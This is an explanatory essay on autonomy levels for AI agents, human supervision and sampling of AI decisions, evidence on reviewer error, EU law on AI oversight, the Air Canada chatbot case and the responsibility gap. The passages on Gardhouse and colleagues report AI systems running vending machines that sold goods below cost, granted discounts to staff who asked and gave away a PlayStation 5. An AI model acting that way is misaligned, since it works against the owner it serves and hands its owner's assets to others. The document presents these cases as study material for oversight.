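Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, propose a limit that developers should never remove. By a fully autonomous agent they mean a system that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". It is the last of five levels, which they distinguish by what the model controls and what people control:

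| Level | What the model controls | What people still control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything | A chatbot that only replies |
| Router | Which of the prepared paths the program takes | What happens on each path | A spam filter |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what details | What the program does with tools | A chatbot that makes one order lookup per reply |
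| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and whether to continue | Which tools exist | The refund chatbot |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including new code | Nothing | None of the three systems |

Mitchell and colleagues used statements about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports to examine how giving up control to a system affects 14 values, such as privacy and accuracy. As people give up more control, some benefits grow, especially how much the system can help. But the risks to safety, security and privacy also grow, and errors can compound over several steps. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers decide which code the system can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting third parties. At the last level, the system writes its own code, which can create security holes that no developer foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues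 find no clear benefit that would justify this risk, and prefer systems that leave people some control.

The main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error.

Mitchell and colleagues also respond to supporters of full autonomy, some of whom argue that building complete agents would help scientists understand human intelligence. Others argue that AGI, which some expect to be fully autonomous, could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anyone develops AGI, people should keep some control over it. They don't show that the benefits would remain under this restriction, but the supporters haven't shown that the benefits depend on full autonomy either.

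A stronger objection is that the missile alarm is only one case where human checking worked. In the chess teams, human involvement eventually made things worse, and Gwern makes a similar point about airline pilots. Whether a person should be able to say no probably depends on how much time they have and whether they can still judge the question. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on what others have written about agents and don't measure how often systems at each level cause harm. Their review is a good guide to what could go wrong, but it doesn't show how fast the risk rises from one level to the next.

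Writing code is also an imperfect place to draw the line. A program that writes and runs code inside a sealed container, with no internet access and nothing valuable to damage, matches the table's description of the last level. It is probably less dangerous than many systems at lower levels, and the phrase "beyond predefined constraints" may be meant to exclude it. Mitchell and colleagues give an example of serious harm at a lower level. An agent with access to a bank account, so that it can shop for its owner, could drain the account. It could do this without writing any code, by calling a payment tool that has no spending limit.

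## Supervising the system and answering for its errors

A refund chatbot can stay within every spending limit and still reject a valid claim. Supervision helps the owner find such errors, and the law largely determines who is responsible for the ones nobody finds in time.

### Four forms of supervision

A supervisor can approve each action, read a sample of past decisions, watch totals, or hear appeals from the people affected. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the more common classification, which puts a person in the loop (approving each decision), on the loop (monitoring and stepping in on exceptions) or over the loop (setting objectives and reviewing overall performance). Appeals have no obvious place in this classification, though they may be the only way an owner hears about a wrongful refusal.

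| Form | Spam filter | Recommender feed | Refund chatbot | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Impractical: someone would have to look at every message | Impractical for each list, but possible for a change to the weights | Suits large refunds | Refusals, and errors that the approver overlooks |
| Sampling afterwards | Suits it: each message is a separate decision | Finds bad posts, but not slow effects on readers | Suits it, if reviewers read whole conversations | Rare errors |
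| Monitoring totals | Useful if the owner breaks them down by type of sender | Suits it, with a comparison group | Useful for refunds, refusals and complaints | Errors that were there from the start |
| Appeal by those affected | Weak: the recipient may not know that the message exists | Weak for readers, better for authors | Suits wrongful refusals | Errors that people don't notice or don't contest |

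In the shop, the software can pause for approval whenever the model calls the refund tool, but this approval step doesn't catch refusals. Appeals can reveal wrongful refusals if customers know how to reach a person. If one in ten wrongly refused customers appeals, and the shop upholds 30 appeals in a month, it has probably wrongly refused about 300 people. Appeals also burden people the system has already harmed, as the policy scholar Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021).

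Totals can reveal a problem that no single decision makes obvious. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and the machine had lost money by the end of the month. One cheap cube could have looked like a promotion, but a weekly profit figure would have shown the trend. The owner has to choose the right totals, though. For example, the share of all mail that Gmail sent to spam in 2020 would not have shown how differently it treated the two parties' campaigns.

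Some systems need more human review than others, even when they are about equally accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The second was presumably better at flagging its doubtful answers. A shop choosing between chatbots should therefore compare how much review each one needs, as well as how often it is right.

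### How many decisions to read

If a system makes an error with probability p, a randomly chosen decision is correct with probability 1 − p, and n such decisions are all correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the reviewer needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3/p

For an error that occurs once in 1,000 decisions, the formula gives 2,995. The table applies the formula to a filter that handles a million messages a day.

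| Error rate | Errors per day | Messages to read for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 299,572 |

The sample size depends on the error rate and hardly at all on the volume of mail, so 2,995 messages are enough whether the filter handles one million or ten million a day. At ten seconds each, one employee can read them in a little over eight hours, about a working day. But the employee will find only about three of the 1,000 errors in a day's million messages. Sampling estimates the error rate but leaves the remaining errors uncorrected. Even if the employee finds no errors, the owner can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, which still allows almost 1,000 errors a day.

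A reviewer can find errors faster by sampling where they are likely to be. Suppose that 600,000 of the million messages go to the spam folder and 200 of those are wanted. These false positives make up 1 in 5,000 of all messages, so a reviewer sampling all the mail needs to read 14,978. Sampling only the spam folder reduces this to 8,986. If 150 of the 200 are among 15,000 messages that scored just above the threshold, a sample of 299 from that group is enough. That sample would miss the other 50, which scored higher, so the reviewer should also read some high-scoring messages.

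Reading other people's mail raises a privacy problem. A provider can ask for volunteers or send test messages, but neither method gives a random sample of real mail.

A shop, by contrast, has too few decisions. With 200 refund requests a day, it would take 15 days to collect 2,995. Common errors need far fewer. At the 3% error rate assumed for the chatbot's refunds, 99 conversations are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. In a 2024 hospital pilot, physicians evaluated 356 (4.7%) of the 7,545 clinic notes that an AI system had drafted, according to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. If those notes were a random sample, the physicians had a 95% chance of seeing any given kind of error that occurred in at least about 1 in 120 notes. They could still have missed a much rarer error, even a dangerous one.

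### Why a recommender needs a comparison group

Reading a sample of ranked lists can't show how a feed changes its readers, because each list may be reasonable and the change may take months. Tracking readers' average interests isn't enough either. If average interest in true crime rises from 0.30 to 0.36 in the three months after a platform introduces a new ranking, the ranking may have caused the rise, or a murder trial may have been in the news.

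To separate the two, the platform can randomly assign some users to a different ranking over the same months. If interest in this comparison group rises from 0.30 to 0.34, the new ranking accounts for about 0.02 of the rise among the other users, and something else accounts for 0.04. Giving the comparison group a chronological feed measures the effect of algorithmic ranking as a whole, while giving it last year's ranking measures only the effect of the update.

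Each group needs only about 1,570 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of the political effect on X, at the usual 5% significance level. The time required is a bigger burden, since the platform has to keep the same people in each group long enough for slow effects to appear. The comparison group should also include new users, because long-standing users may still follow accounts that the old feed led them to, as happened on X.

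Even a well-run comparison can underestimate the total effect. If the main ranking rewards angry posts, authors will write more of them, and people in the comparison group will see those posts too. Both groups then become angrier, so the difference between them is only part of the change.

### Whether users' controls change the feed

Users can only partly supervise their YouTube feeds by rejecting what they don't want. For Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Ricks and McCrosky recruited 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a "stop recommending" button to YouTube. The button sent one of YouTube's own feedback signals or, for a randomly chosen group, did nothing. The researchers counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones. Compared with the button that did nothing, "don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations,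 removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "dislike" 12% and "not interested" 11%.

Liu, Wu and Resnick got a very different result in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023). Their automated accounts watched many videos on one topic and then repeatedly applied a single control. "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page. However, no control had much effect on the recommendations beside a playing video.

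The two studies probably measured different things. An automated account that repeatedly rejects one topic sends a much clearer signal than a person who rejects an occasional video but keeps watching similar ones. The first study is the better guide to what ordinary users experience, although its volunteers cared enough about the problem to install an extension. The second shows that the control can work for someone persistent. In Liu and colleagues' survey of 300 US users, 44% didn't know the "not interested" button existed, so such persistence may be rare. A platform that relies on user controls should therefore test them against a button that does nothing and report how many people use them.

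### Whether reviewers catch errors

Every form of supervision except the automatic monitoring of totals depends on people recognising errors. Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. In his view, the policies do harm because they give agencies a reason to adopt faulty software and someone to blame when it fails. He has also discussed Gmail's spam protection as an example of software that human oversight doesn't always control. According to Ford School (2025)'s summary of his comments to the *Financial Times*, one reason is that overseers have many cases and little time.

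Newer experiments support part of this. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

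A refund policy produces errors of this last kind. An employee will probably notice a refund of $540.40 for a $54.04 bottle, but may not notice that the customer had already used the one exchange allowed on the order. The low catch rate also increases the number of decisions a reviewer has to sample. A reviewer who recognises 31% of errors has to read 9,663 decisions for a 95% chance of recognising an error that occurs once in 1,000, compared with 2,995 for a reviewer who recognises every error.

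Beck and colleagues also made half of the participants type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. Those participants rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse. A shop should therefore avoid an approval screen where "yes" takes one click and "no" requires a written explanation. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it.

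The experiment is limited evidence about real supervision. More than half of the figures that counted towards the results were wrong, whereas a reviewer of a good system may see hundreds of correct decisions in a row, which probably makes it harder to stay alert. Only four of the counted figures were wrong, so the catch rate for each kind of error may reflect the difficulty of one or two tables.

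A reviewer who isn't sure should be able to say so, but AI advice seems to discourage this. Across the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with access to AI advice almost stopped answering "I don't know", although the advice was usually wrong. They gave more wrong answers and felt more confident. Paying them for accuracy helped somewhat, unlike the bonus in the emissions study, but they still said "I don't know" much less often than people without the advice.

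Reviewers can also fail without deferring to the system. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Some worked alone, some saw grades from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and others saw grades from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had and that relying on the second could lead them to discriminate.

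The warning about discrimination evidently wasn't enough to make participants good supervisors. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. Those who worked alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and turned into a preference for men with the discriminatory one. But participants hardly deferred to either model. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by following the model throughout. They overrode the models partly to suit their own preferences.

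Some results are more encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who check court files in cases that a creditor can win because the debtor hasn't responded. An AI assistant that cited passages from the file raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time by over 25%. *For the record*, a review of the medical evidence, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions may be especially hard to spot, according to the same paper, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. People who check an inbox for missing mail face the same difficulty.

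Differences in the reviewers and their tasks may explain much of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, and four without it. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the tasks, while all four studies without such evidence used experts on tasks like those in their own jobs. But the professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues tested were also doing something close to their jobs, so expertise doesn't fully explain the difference. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on oversight is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, so none of these figures applies directly to a shop.

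The shop can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in their work. Suppose it plants 100 faulty refund requests over several months and employees catch 60. If they also catch 12 real errors in that time, there were probably about 20 in total, assuming the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones. The catch rate also changes which refunds are worth checking. A $3 check that catches only 60% of mistakes pays for itself on refunds above about $167, rather than the $100 threshold for a reviewer who catches every mistake.

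### What European law requires

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the EU's AI Act doesn't use "agent" as a legal category. An owner's duties depend on what the system does, in which field and to whom. Nannini and colleagues therefore advise companies that provide such systems to begin with a complete inventory of external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This inventory is close to the description an assessor writes at the start.

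Article 14 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses the Act's explicit mention of automation bias. Under the Act, the design should help overseers remain aware of this bias, but Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt that awareness is enough.

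These duties don't apply yet. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. They also think the Act's approach to oversight is a poor fit for systems built to run largely without people.

An ordinary spam filter, feed or refund chatbot probably isn't high-risk, but a small change of purpose can make it so. Nannini and colleagues classify a customer-service system as high-risk if a company integrates it into decisions about credit or insurance, and they also classify software that screens job applications as high-risk. An employer who extended a mail filter to rank applicants' emails would therefore take on duties that didn't apply to the filter's original use.

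Under Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have a separate duty to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the context. The duty covers chatbots that only answer questions as well as those that issue refunds, but disclosure doesn't make their answers more accurate.

The Digital Services Act covers recommender systems on online platforms, with exemptions for small companies. Article 27 requires a platform to explain in plain language the main parameters of its recommender, including why some count more than others, and any options for changing them. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling (Article 38) and assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from their recommenders (Articles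 34 and 35).

Being able to keep a feed without profiling easily matters as much as having the option. In October 2025, after a complaint by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose such a feed and to preserve their choice. Previously, the apps had switched back to the profiled feed.

If a platform demotes a post because it considers the post illegal or against its rules, Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act generally entitles the author to a statement of reasons. Article 20 lets the author complain to the platform, which may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. An author whose post simply scores low in the ranking has neither right, so appeals cover only a small part of a feed's ranking.

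### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

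The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add an employee who approves everything. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* also criticises this weakness. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited one way of avoiding the rule, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that it merely supplied scores and that banks made the decisions.

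The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If the score had counted only as preparation, the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA claimed not to have decided anything. *Better together*, an article on oversight under the AI Act, cites the judgment as establishing a link between human intervention and fairness.

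Suppose a shop buys fraud scores from another company, and its employees refuse nearly every customer with a score above 80. On the Court's reasoning, the scoring company may be making the decisions, even though an employee clicks "refuse" each time. The shop can measure how much its staff rely on the score by counting how often they depart from it. Misfiling an advertisement clearly isn't significant enough for Article 22, and refusing a $54.04 refund probably isn't either, but closing a customer's account might be.

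The Court added to the right to an explanation in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula alone was not enough. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that companies could use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. Owners should check whether this proposal, which is separate from the change that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, has become law before relying on it.

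### Air Canada's chatbot

A company can be liable for its chatbot's answers to customers even if the chatbot has no tools. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the answer, he could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer also linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction afterwards, but Air Canada refused.

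Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 it found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, because Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal didn't accept the link as a defence, because customers had no reason to trust one part of the airline's website more than another. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 including interest and fees.

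*Moffatt v. Air Canada* doesn't bind other courts, and the airline gave the tribunal little evidence about how its chatbot worked. A company that could show careful testing might have a better defence against a negligence claim. But the outcome didn't depend on whether the chatbot met any definition of an agent. The spending limits that a shop puts on refunds wouldn't have prevented the loss either, since the chatbot only displayed text. Checking a sample of its conversations about bereavement fares against the policy could have revealed the error.

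### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that there may be nobody responsible for what a learning machine does. In his view, people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can know and control it. The makers and operators of a learning machine can't fully predict what it will do after it has learned, so he thought it would be unfair to blame them and senseless to blame the machine.

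However, the people who deploy a system choose its limits. When the *Wall Street Journal* hosted the vending machine, it lost over $1,000 and the AI system running it gave away a PlayStation 5, as Gardhouse and colleagues recount. Whoever let the system set prices without a minimum could easily have foreseen that it might set a price too low, even though nobody could have predicted that particular gift. Responsibility usually requires foreseeing the kind of harm, not the exact event. Similarly, a shop that lets its chatbot issue refunds up to $100 has accepted that some of them will be mistakes.

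This reply is weaker when the deployer didn't understand the choice or had no real control over it. A small shop may rent a chatbot whose vendor replaces the model overnight, and the chatbot then handles exchanges differently. The shop chose the refund limit, the vendor chose the model, and another company may have trained it. Gardhouse and colleagues discuss this as the problem of many hands, in which responsibility is so divided that each party can blame another. It differs from Matthias's gap because several people had some control, and it is hard to work out how much each had. Contracts and records of changes can help with that.

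*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes two conditions for attributing responsibility, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to people's reasons, so if a shop adopts a more generous refund policy, its chatbot should grant more refunds. Tracing means that someone can follow the behaviour back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A chatbot can meet the tracking condition but fail the tracing one if it follows the refund policy but nobody at the shop knows what the vendor has changed in it.

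Adding a reviewer can make tracing responsibility for an error look easier than it is. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) argues that a person's presence doesn't by itself keep accountability intact. An employee who approves 400 refunds in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. When one is wrong, the record will show that employee's name, although the manager who set the quota had more control over the error rate. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

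The shop can mostly close the gap for the refund chatbot in advance by naming who sets each limit, who may change the model and who reads the samples. The gap is harder to close for a feed. If a ranking slightly shifts millions of readers' opinions, no reader can show what they lost, and the engineers may have approved each change on reasonable evidence. The platform still chose the weights and decided whether to keep a comparison group. If it kept none, it can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen the effect, because it chose not to measure it.
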